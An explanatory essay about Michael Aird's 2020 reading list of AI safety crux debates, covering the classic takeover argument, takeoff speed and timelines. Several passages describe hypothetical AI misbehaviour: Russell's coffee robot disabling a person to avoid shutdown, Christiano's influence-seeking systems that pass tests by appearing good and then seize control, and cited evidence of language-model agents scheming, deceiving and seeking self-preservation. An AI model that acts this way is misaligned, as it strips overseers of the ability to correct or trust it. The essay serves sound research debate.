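# Michael Aird's 2020 collection of discussions of key AI safety cruxes

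## What the list contains and how it was made

*Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* is an annotated reading list that the researcher Michael Aird posted in March 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationality community. It now has 35 entries, including essays, talks, interviews and comment threads. In most of them, people argue about whether advanced AI threatens humanity, how it might do so, and what work would reduce the danger. In the rest, one person explains a view on these questions clearly enough for others to see where they disagree.

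Most of these works concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some researchers hold that if very capable systems pursued something else, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, wrote in its introduction to the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020) that such arguments had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropy and many career changes. Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of the field but was not yet comfortable urging people to leave other good work for it, because he thought the arguments needed much closer analysis first.

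People who agreed that AI was dangerous often disagreed about why. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) observed that writers had produced plenty of arguments for AI risk but had said much less about the reasons to favour one argument over another, and they mapped the disagreements. Aird's list was a less laborious part of the same effort, collecting the places where people were discussing these disagreements.

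### Aird in 2020, and the date of the list

Aird writes on LessWrong as MichaelA. He published nine full posts there between 29 January and 9 March 2020. Four dealt with information hazards (harms that can come from spreading true information) and other ways well-meant work can backfire. Two were about AI: a review of an article on values and alignment, and a commentary on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse.

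In September 2020, Aird mentioned in *MichaelA's Quick takes*, a thread on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, that many of their writings from this period came out of work with Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk. In the same thread, in May 2021, Aird put their research experience at about six full-time months in academia, which had yielded one paper, and about one full-time year at effective altruism organisations. Aird was therefore fairly new to the field when compiling the list in March 2020. Aird went on to a career in it, and in *All of MichaelA's Comments + Replies* mentions co-leading the AI governance and strategy team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and making grants for EA Funds.

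The list is a shortform comment, a short piece that an author adds to their own running thread, though people tend to call it a post. It does not appear among Aird's full posts. Aird used the name "collections" for posted lists of sources, quotes, definitions or terms on one topic, and nearly all of the early ones were shortform comments. Aird (2020) explained in *Suggestion* that most of them were short and "pretty much just lists", and did not feel refined enough to stand alone. Aird acknowledged the drawback that people who would have wanted a collection could easily miss it, because the EA Forum displayed shortform comments less prominently than full posts and its search results showed the author's name without a snippet of the comment.

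Aird almost certainly posted the list at 7:42 UTC on 28 March 2020. The date comes from the record LessWrong keeps under each post of later pages that link to it. The record under Cottier and Shah's post includes two comments from Aird's shortform thread, posted that day at 7:42 and 8:26. The second is almost certainly a reader's reply, because the first reply to the list suggested that Aird add Cottier and Shah's post. Aird answered, "meant to add that but apparently missed it", and added it.

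Aird first published the list without the one post that had tried to chart the cruxes, which suggests that Aird put it together quickly. The post was added after a short exchange. The list ends with a promise to keep adding to it and a request that readers mention other relevant work in a comment. Aird did add to it later, since the entry now at the top, the Garfinkel interview, came out in July 2020, more than three months after the list.

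### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion or plan if it changed. A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that, if settled, would move one of them towards the other's conclusion.

An invented case with numbers makes the difference plain. Two donors have $1 million each, and both want to save as many lives as they can in expectation, that is, counting each life by the probability of saving it. They agree that $1 million spent on bed nets against malaria would save 200 lives. They agree that the same sum spent on AI safety research would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by one millionth of its present value, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. They disagree about one thing only, the present probability of that catastrophe, *p*. The expected number of lives saved by the research grant is

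8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × *p* = 8,000*p*

and this equals the 200 lives from bed nets when *p* = 200 / 8,000 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The first donor puts *p* at 10%, which makes the research grant worth 800 lives, so this donor funds research. The second puts *p* at 1%, which makes the grant worth 80 lives, and buys nets. The value of *p* is a crux for each donor, because the first would switch to nets if it were below 2.5% and the second would switch to research if it were above 2.5%. It is also a double crux between them, because evidence that *p* is 5% would move the second donor to research, while evidence that it is 2% would move the first to nets.

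Many disagreements have no such effect. If the second donor had put *p* at 4%, the grant would have been worth 320 lives on that donor's figures and 800 on the first donor's, which put *p* at 10%. Both would have funded research despite their disagreement.

A person can also have cruxes that don't help in a given conversation. The first donor's choice depends on the effect of the grant as well as on *p*. With *p* at 10%, the donor would choose differently if the research cut the risk by less than a quarter of a millionth, so the effect of the grant is a crux for this donor. But it is not a double crux, because both donors accept the figure of one millionth, and discussing it would not explain why one buys nets and the other does not.

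Cruxes about AI can seldom be reduced to a single number, and people usually differ on several at once. Their cruxes also change over time. Aird's list includes *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020), the edited transcript of a talk Buck Shlegeris gave to Stanford's effective altruism club in January 2020. He warned at the start that many of his claims would probably look dumb to him within a year. The talk is one of the few entries in which someone sets out to state their own cruxes under that name.

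### What Aird let in

Aird set a loose rule for inclusion, accepting any work that served to "highlight disagreements, cruxes, debates, assumptions, etc." about the importance of AI safety, which risks are most likely, or which strategies deserve priority. One obvious example is the long exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2008 to 2013. Another is a 2019 debate in which AI researchers including Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio argued about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

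Aird then widened the rule to include works that lay out one view clearly, even if they spend little time on the alternatives. He reasoned that readers can compare a clear statement with their own opinion and find where the two differ. "Prosaic AI alignment", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, seems to be an entry of this kind.

The second rule has no clear limit. Any good essay on AI risk states a view clearly, so the list could have been several times as long. Aird acknowledged this, writing "I'm not sure precisely where to draw the boundaries", but gave no test for clarity and no account of works considered and rejected.

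Aird sorted the entries under four headings and ordered them from newest to oldest within each. Three terms help explain the second heading. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a technology, equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. "FOOM" is community slang for a takeoff too fast for anyone to react.

| Heading | 2020 | 2019 | 2018 | Earlier | Total |
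|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, or focused on technical work | 6 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Takeoff speed, discontinuity, FOOM | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Governance and strategy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Somewhat less relevant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All entries | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 35 |

Thirty-three of the 35 entries date from 2018 to 2020. The two older ones are the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and a series of interviews on AI risk that Alexander Kruel began in 2011. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did the most to bring the classic argument to a wide public, has no entry, although several of the listed works largely respond to similar arguments. Nearly all of the collection therefore comes from a period of less than three years, when people inside the field were picking apart its founding arguments.

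The entries come mostly from a fairly small group of people. Christiano wrote or delivered four and is interviewed in a fifth, and Garfinkel has three. Much of the rest first appeared on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Critics from outside the group appear mainly in debates and interviews.

I would be wary of reading much into the sizes of the headings.

Three of the nine entries under takeoff are about timelines, meaning forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, rather than how fast things change once it does. Two works with "AI governance" in their titles, a conversation between Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung and a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, are under the first heading rather than the third. Together with the two entries under the third heading, this makes at least four entries on governance.

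### Aird's notes, and what they leave to the reader

About a dozen entries include a remark, and most of these are practical. One gives the minute at which the key graph appears in a Christiano talk, and another recommends a comment by the blogger Scott Alexander beneath the listed post. For Christiano's "What failure looks like", Aird linked two critiques, a set of counter-critiques and a further commentary.

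Aird bolded the works that "very subjectively" seemed especially worth reading. Aird had not read everything on the list, so plain type can mean either that Aird thought less of a work or that Aird had not read it. For example, Aird had not yet read Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and noted that it might deserve bold. Aird also noted having watched a 2018 talk by Garfinkel too long ago to be sure whether it did.

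Aird listed discussions of cruxes, but he did not state any of the beliefs on which two camps differ, summarise anyone's position, or say which arguments were stronger. He used bold type to recommend works, which does not mean he thought they were right. A newcomer learns from the entry on Hanson and Yudkowsky that the two debated FOOM, but not which of them expected it.

Cottier and Shah had already written a post that sets out the questions themselves. It has 15 headed questions, such as whether present machine learning techniques will scale to human-level ability, and a diagram with arrows showing which answers favour which approaches to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's later post *the crux list* also sets out the questions. He says it is long because people bring such different intuitions and models of the future to the subject.

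Aird linked to discussions, so he could avoid some choices that Cottier and Shah had to make in stating the questions themselves. They confined their diagram to ideas closely tied to AI systems "optimizing adversarially against humans", and commenters soon pointed out that this left out deliberate misuse of AI, timelines, and whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. The diagram had, in the words of one reply, a "clutter budget" that limited what it could include. A list of links has almost no such limit, and Aird could include both a governance agenda and a technical essay without deciding how they bear on each other.

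## Disagreements about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe

Much of the debate on Aird's list concerns the case for worrying about AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom made when they founded the field. Some of the listed writers defend this case, some attack it, and others think AI is dangerous for different reasons.

### The classic argument

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, gives a compact version, although he does not necessarily endorse it. Its premises are roughly these:

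1. One AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person.
2. It behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome.
3. Nobody can write down a function that captures everything people value, so the system maximises something else.
4. Whatever that is, the system can get more of it by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
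5. It has advanced too fast for anyone to notice the mistake and correct it.

If all five premises hold, the system seizes control and builds a future with very little of what people value. The fourth is instrumental convergence. The first and last depend on a sudden jump in ability, which is debated separately.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) doubted that this story matched how people build AI. In the story's best-known version, a factory owner receives a finished superintelligence and types in "maximize paperclip production", and the system turns the world into paperclips. Machine learning roughly reverses that order. Developers choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable under its influence. The story also assumes that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn because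 nobody can state them precisely. But developers had already trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can state precisely how to do those things either.

Ngo's "target loading problem" can be read as a reply. Developers can reward a neural network only on a finite set of examples, and the network may generalise from them in ways no person would. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans came to want many other things. On this view, a system could learn subtle behaviour in training and still pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

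Garfinkel did not consider his objections decisive. He still thought AI safety and governance more promising than most causes, partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people worked on them with the very long term in mind. But it bothered him that people had published so little for or against the classic argument. One response, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, agreed that the field had no good critics, because sceptical machine learning researchers did not think the arguments worth their time. Garfinkel returned to the subject in his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, which has segments on the "brain in a box" (a single system that leaps ahead of everything else), other forms advanced AI might take, and the implications of smoother progress.

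### The coffee robot

Some of those sceptics did engage on Facebook in 2019. LessWrong hosts a copy of their exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). The debate began with an article by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee.

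To illustrate his point, suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that *q* is the probability that a person switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the person alone, its average reward is 1 − *q*. If it can disable the person first without losing any reward, its reward is 1. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever *q* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

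LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. In the arithmetic, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for disabling anyone, which lowers the reward for doing so to 1 − *c*. The robot then leaves the person alone if *c* is greater than *q*. Zador pointed out that people fight back, and the risk of retaliation lowers the same reward even if the designer adds no penalty. LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that people could add new terms to its objective when it misbehaved. He said a specialised machine built to stop a rogue AI would beat it if the two had similar computing power.

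These points are consistent with Russell's result, which concerns a robot whose only objective is coffee. The participants disagreed about whether people would build such a system by accident. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats for designers to add each one by hand. Russell cited Facebook, which had maximised clicks on a platform used by billions and then had to stop because that was the wrong objective. LeCun drew the opposite lesson from this case, because the company had seen bad effects and changed the objective, as societies do with laws.

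The crux of LeCun and Russell's disagreement is whether people will keep the ability to correct their mistakes. Late in the exchange, LeCun wrote that he and Russell might agree that objectives need updating, but that he saw little risk of anyone accidentally building a system that was both dangerous enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, who had tried to summarise both sides, worried that more powerful systems would exploit mistakes more easily, do more damage with them and leave less time to react.

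### Fodor's estimate and Shah's reply

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about 10%. In *Critical review of The Precipice*, Fodor (2020) arrived at 0.05% by splitting the catastrophe into four steps and multiplying their probabilities, though he warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously.

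Fodor doubted that intelligence alone brings power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took over existing organisations by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, and he thought a machine without a body would struggle to do that. He also doubted that AI would maximise anything, since people often settle for what is good enough. Even an AI that did take over might later change its goals.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing during the pandemic, and that if gaining power depends on some quality other than intelligence, future systems might have more of that quality too. He thought there was less than a 1% chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. He also gave two estimates of his own, one using Fodor's steps and one for a world with many AI systems.

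| Step, given the ones before it | Fodor | Shah, same steps | Shah, many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People develop AI that outperforms them at nearly everything | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It gains the power to take over | 10% | 5% | 10%, together with the next row |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% | |
| Humanity dies out or never regains control | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Total | 0.05% | about 1% | about 8% |

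For the same steps, Shah's total is about 24 times Fodor's, and the last row alone accounts for a factor of ten. Shah was nonetheless more sceptical than Fodor that a single system would gain the power to take over. His figure approaches Ord's only when many systems have the motive and act together, which differs from the classic story.

Shah agreed with Fodor that Ord had leaned too heavily on reward-maximising agents. He preferred the argument in Russell's book *Human Compatible* that AI research aims to build systems that optimise whatever objective people specify, and that full success would very probably end in disaster. Another commenter objected that real training comes nowhere near perfect optimisation, and compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. Shah said that if he did not know how big was too big, that would be a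 good reason to stop. The commenter was more worried about "inner misalignment", in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Fodor's doubts about deep learning look weaker now than when he raised them. He objected that Atari games, which AI systems had learned to play, have a clear score that real life often lacks. Shah bet that AI would work well without such a score within five years, and in March 2023 he added a note that ChatGPT had shown this.

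ChatGPT's success also supports Garfinkel's view that training can instil behaviour nobody could write down. But that success does not resolve the target loading problem, because a system that behaves well in familiar cases may still pursue the wrong goal in new ones.

### Two slower routes

Paul Christiano accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but thinks the classic story of how it would happen is probably wrong. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two processes that could occur together in a world where AI is used across the economy.

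In one scenario, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, which institutions already favour. A campaign can use trial and error to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use it in the same way to help him decide whether he *should* vote for her, because there is no quick measure of success at that. Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, and end up hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

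For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for humans to repair, and the repairs pass to machines that also pursue what is easy to measure. People do get richer for some time, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

In the other process, training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims to gain influence would also score well if it understood that good scores bring influence. Christiano feared that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while few are close to the intended goal. He was somewhat reassured that training changes policies gradually, because a system might learn roughly the right goal before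 it was sophisticated enough to score well just as a way to gain influence. Overall, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Testing for good behaviour may then reward systems that only appear to behave well. These systems remain useful as long as being useful gains them influence. Then, in a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems fail together and people can no longer recover control. Christiano calls this the "bang". It doesn't require a single dominant system or a sudden jump in ability, although he added that very fast progress would make events more like the classic story, which takes place inside one AI lab.

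### The economists' test

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fears did not fit what economists know about agency failures. He had earlier told Yudkowsky that his fears did not fit what economists know about growth. Agency failures arise when a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. The agent can then extract an "agency rent", a gain above the minimum needed to get the work done. Hanson read Christiano as predicting rents so large that humanity would be worse off than if it had never used AI.

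Aird's list includes a 2020 response by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents. He said no. If people owned all of an economy worth 100, and AI expanded it to 1,000 while AI systems came to control 600 through many ordinary rents, people's wealth would quadruple to 400 but their share would fall from 100% to 40%. Christiano was worried about this loss of share, and about a conflict with AI systems that had grown rich in this way. Economic models estimate what an agent can extract, but they don't cover what happens if the agent later uses the money to buy a gun and shoot the employer.

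Carlier and Davidson found the economics no more useful against the classic argument. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas the catastrophe in the classic argument comes from an action nobody foresaw. Models in which the agent is cleverer than the principal are also rare. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

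Part of Hanson's objection still holds. If AI systems can extract almost no rents, it is harder for them to become rich, which makes Christiano's route less likely. Carlier and Davidson expected that complex, hard-to-monitor tasks would raise rents, while competition among easily copied AI systems would lower them, but they did not know which effect would be stronger.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the comparison to existing systems rather than forecasts. It cites recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people or other agents. It treats this "scheming" as a case of misaligned goals and hidden information, which economists already study. If the evidence holds up outside experiments, it counts against LeCun's view that machines will lack such goals unless someone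 builds them in. The evidence does not show how much influence AI systems could gain by deceiving people.

### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions an assumption behind most of these scenarios, that very capable AI will consist of agents with broad, long-term goals. Drexler expects "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Together they could exceed human ability at almost everything, including AI research, without any single system having broad, long-term goals.

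In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah give reasons to expect advanced AI to be a set of specialised services and reasons to expect it to be a single agent. The case for services is that AI systems in 2019 mostly lacked lasting goals spanning many fields, and that human economies run on specialists. On the other hand, separate services must share information and may work at cross purposes, and machine learning had recently done well with single systems trained end to end. Even if services could do everything, people might still build agents because agents were more efficient or easier to think about.

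Christiano's "bang" does not depend on the answer. He thought that avoiding end-to-end training might make influence-seeking less likely to arise, because people would understand the parts better. But he also thought that once it had arisen, a messy economy of many systems would give it more places to spread. In 2026, developers combine many systems, as Drexler expected, but the parts are often general-purpose agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* finds that AI agents have the same conflicts of interest with each other as with their users.

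### Are they defending the same argument?

Before attending a conference on beneficial AI in January 2019, Ngo thought that people's reasons for concern were aspects of one idea. He left thinking there were at least six arguments, and that a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Two are the classic argument and the target loading problem. A third, which he takes from Christiano, is that companies and countries that slow down to align their AI will lose out to those that do not, until AI systems with the wrong values control most resources.

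The other three arguments would apply even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Wei Dai had argued that no human is safe with absolute power, because anyone's values might drift into something terrible over a long enough time. People could also use obedient AI to invent weapons or make a dictatorship permanent. A perfect method for giving AI the right goal would solve the target loading problem but wouldn't stop people from inventing those weapons. The broadest argument is that AGI will change the world so much that learning to steer it must be worthwhile.

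Ngo was uneasy about this abundance. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may have been looking for reasons to believe it. Garfinkel had made the same point in his 2018 talk, where he called it "justification drift" and admitted to some himself. Concern about existential accidents had first drawn him to AI, but he now gave more weight to the danger that AI would destabilise international politics. Ngo also offered a more charitable comparison, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidents, political instability or a runaway chain reaction. They would have been right to worry, even though they disagreed about the reasons and some of those reasons were wrong.

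Tom Sittler's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), also on the list, considers what happens to the alignment problem if there is no sudden jump in AI ability. Cottier and Shah thought that support for the idea of such a jump had fallen considerably in a few years, but they could not tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had arrived with different views. A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* thought that either would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but that a mere change of emphasis by the original authors would not be.

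Garfinkel knew technical researchers who had once worried about an intelligence explosion and now gave reasons for concern that did not depend on one. Yudkowsky's view, however, has changed little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the 2025 book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky has warned for decades that AI might soon exceed human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal. People therefore now make the newer arguments alongside the classic one. Someone who no longer expects a sudden jump in AI abilities but is exactly as worried as before should be able to say which other argument has increased their concern enough to offset that change.

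### One path through Cottier and Shah's diagram

One path through the diagram starts at the box "Agentive AGI?", which is about whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit.

A reader who answers yes has more reason to expect a superintelligence that resists correction. Such a system might deceive people or find a way around each safeguard, which makes it more plausible that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise in advance. If so, testing and repair are not enough, and the reader is likely to favour research that seeks something close to a proof of alignment before anyone switches the system on.

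A reader who answers no is closer to Drexler's view. With no single agent working against its overseers, people have a better chance of seeing failures and correcting course. Two further boxes can lead this reader back to the dangerous branch. The first covers whether agents have advantages that would tempt people to build them anyway, and the second covers whether agents might emerge by accident from something else, as humans with their own goals emerged from natural selection.

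Someone who expects AI systems to be agents could still avoid the demand for near-proof through "corrigible" systems, which try to help their overseer and to learn what the overseer wants. If corrigibility has a "broad basin", a system that starts out roughly right will tend to correct its remaining errors, so people can rely more on experiment. Cottier and Shah said the idea was still vague and that people disagreed about how much more theory it needed.

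The arrows represent evidence that makes an answer more or less likely, not logical proof, and some plausible arrows are missing. In 2021, a commenter noticed that no arrow ran from AI services to correcting course through feedback, although better tools should make such correction easier.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites evidence of scheming that is most directly relevant to the box about hidden failures. An agent willing to deceive its user may also hide its mistakes, so people who plan to correct failures as they appear may not see them.

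## Disagreements about the speed of AI progress and the work to prioritise

People who plan to notice and correct AI's failures need time to do so, and how much they get depends partly on takeoff. Takeoff is the only individual question with its own heading in *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment*.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The oldest entry under that heading is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, a debate that began in 2008 on a blog Hanson and Yudkowsky shared. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

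Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, based his argument on "optimization power", the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection and engineers both have this power, but the cats that natural selection produces do not improve natural selection, and engineers cannot rewrite their own brains. He argued that an AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements. Each gain would then make the next one easier to find, and past economic growth would be a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

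Hanson preferred ideas that economists had already tested. By his count, there had been only three sudden, lasting jumps in the rate of growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought better ways of sharing innovations explained all three, and that each jump had spread its gains more evenly than the one before. Dozens of other factors had produced no such jump, so he saw little reason to expect one from an AI's ability to redesign itself. In his view, a machine in a basement would have to invent faster than a world of people who trade and copy each other's inventions.

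He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people think and therefore build better tools. Engelbart understood much of what makes software useful today, but his team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools accounted for too little of his team's performance. If a team makes a tool 50% better and the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25%. Copying and pasting is a small part of thinking, whereas an AI's own design affects all of its thinking.

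In 2011 the two debated again at Jane Street, a trading firm, where Hanson said somebody ought to work on Yudkowsky's scenario and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. They still disagreed. Someone who argued with Yudkowsky ten years later suggested in *late 2021 miri conversations ama discussion* that this was because both rounds had run into different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, which are hard to pin down. Hanson would not rely on a concept that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and Yudkowsky thought the familiar cases all assumed unmodified human brains. There was no self-improving AI to observe, so they had no obvious fact to check.

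### How slow is "slow"?

Christiano gave the argument a measurable form in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four years have to end before that one year starts, because otherwise any growing economy would count as a slow takeoff. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, quotes his definition alongside an older one from Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

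If output doubles in *T* years at a steady yearly rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month | about 409,500% |

The first row is roughly the world's recent pace of growth. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate, passes through growth about six times as fast. Hanson's extrapolation from the three earlier transitions led roughly to the last row. He was sceptical that one machine would get far ahead of everyone else, but he still expected fast economic growth.

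Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as much impact. He therefore expected weaker AI to push annual growth to perhaps 50%, probably some years before AI made the economy double in a year. The best objection he knew was that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but build no technology. If the last systems before AGI resemble chimpanzees in this way, they will hardly affect the economy, and the change will come all at once. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful.

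Yudkowsky later objected to the measure itself. He thought economic growth might stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. In that case, output would never double in four years or in one, and people watching the economy would get no warning.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Christiano thought history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until April 2020, attempts to check this. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from friends, online questions and a bounty. They looked for data on measures each might have affected, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

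AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it put a technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units, has been gaining two a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

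| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them all, from the Pyramid of Djoser to a 1987 superconductor. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 5% over fifty years. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that people thought were prone to jumps.

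The study covers two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contains a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace noted that two trends are a small sample.

The individual cases are more helpful than the average because several show how much depends on the choice of measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead if one expected ships to grow at a steady rate, but 11 to 13 years ahead if one expected their growth to keep accelerating.

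Aircraft are perhaps the most instructive case for AI. They improved steadily from 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when the first nonstop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. An AI system could likewise improve steadily at a job for years but be of little use until it is reliable enough to do the job alone. Its test scores would rise smoothly while its effect on the economy jumped. Christiano's argument is weaker in areas where a slightly worse system is useless.

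Grace also found that 15 of the trends had sharply changed speed at some point, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a pause in which to catch up.

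### The suspicion about short timelines

In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), also on Aird's list, Jessica Taylor argued that people in AI have a motive to say that AGI is near, because doing so brings them money and influence. She gave the example of an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, so outsiders could not check the claim. The organisation said that publishing its reasons would help others build AGI sooner.

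A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive for making it, and people who say AGI is far away may have motives too, such as wanting to seem sensible. Her point about secrecy is harder to answer, and it applies to the most striking forecast of 2026.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

That forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

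In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of one leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times, for which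 the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers are therefore close to the position Taylor complained about. They are somewhat better off, because METR does not work for Anthropic, saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

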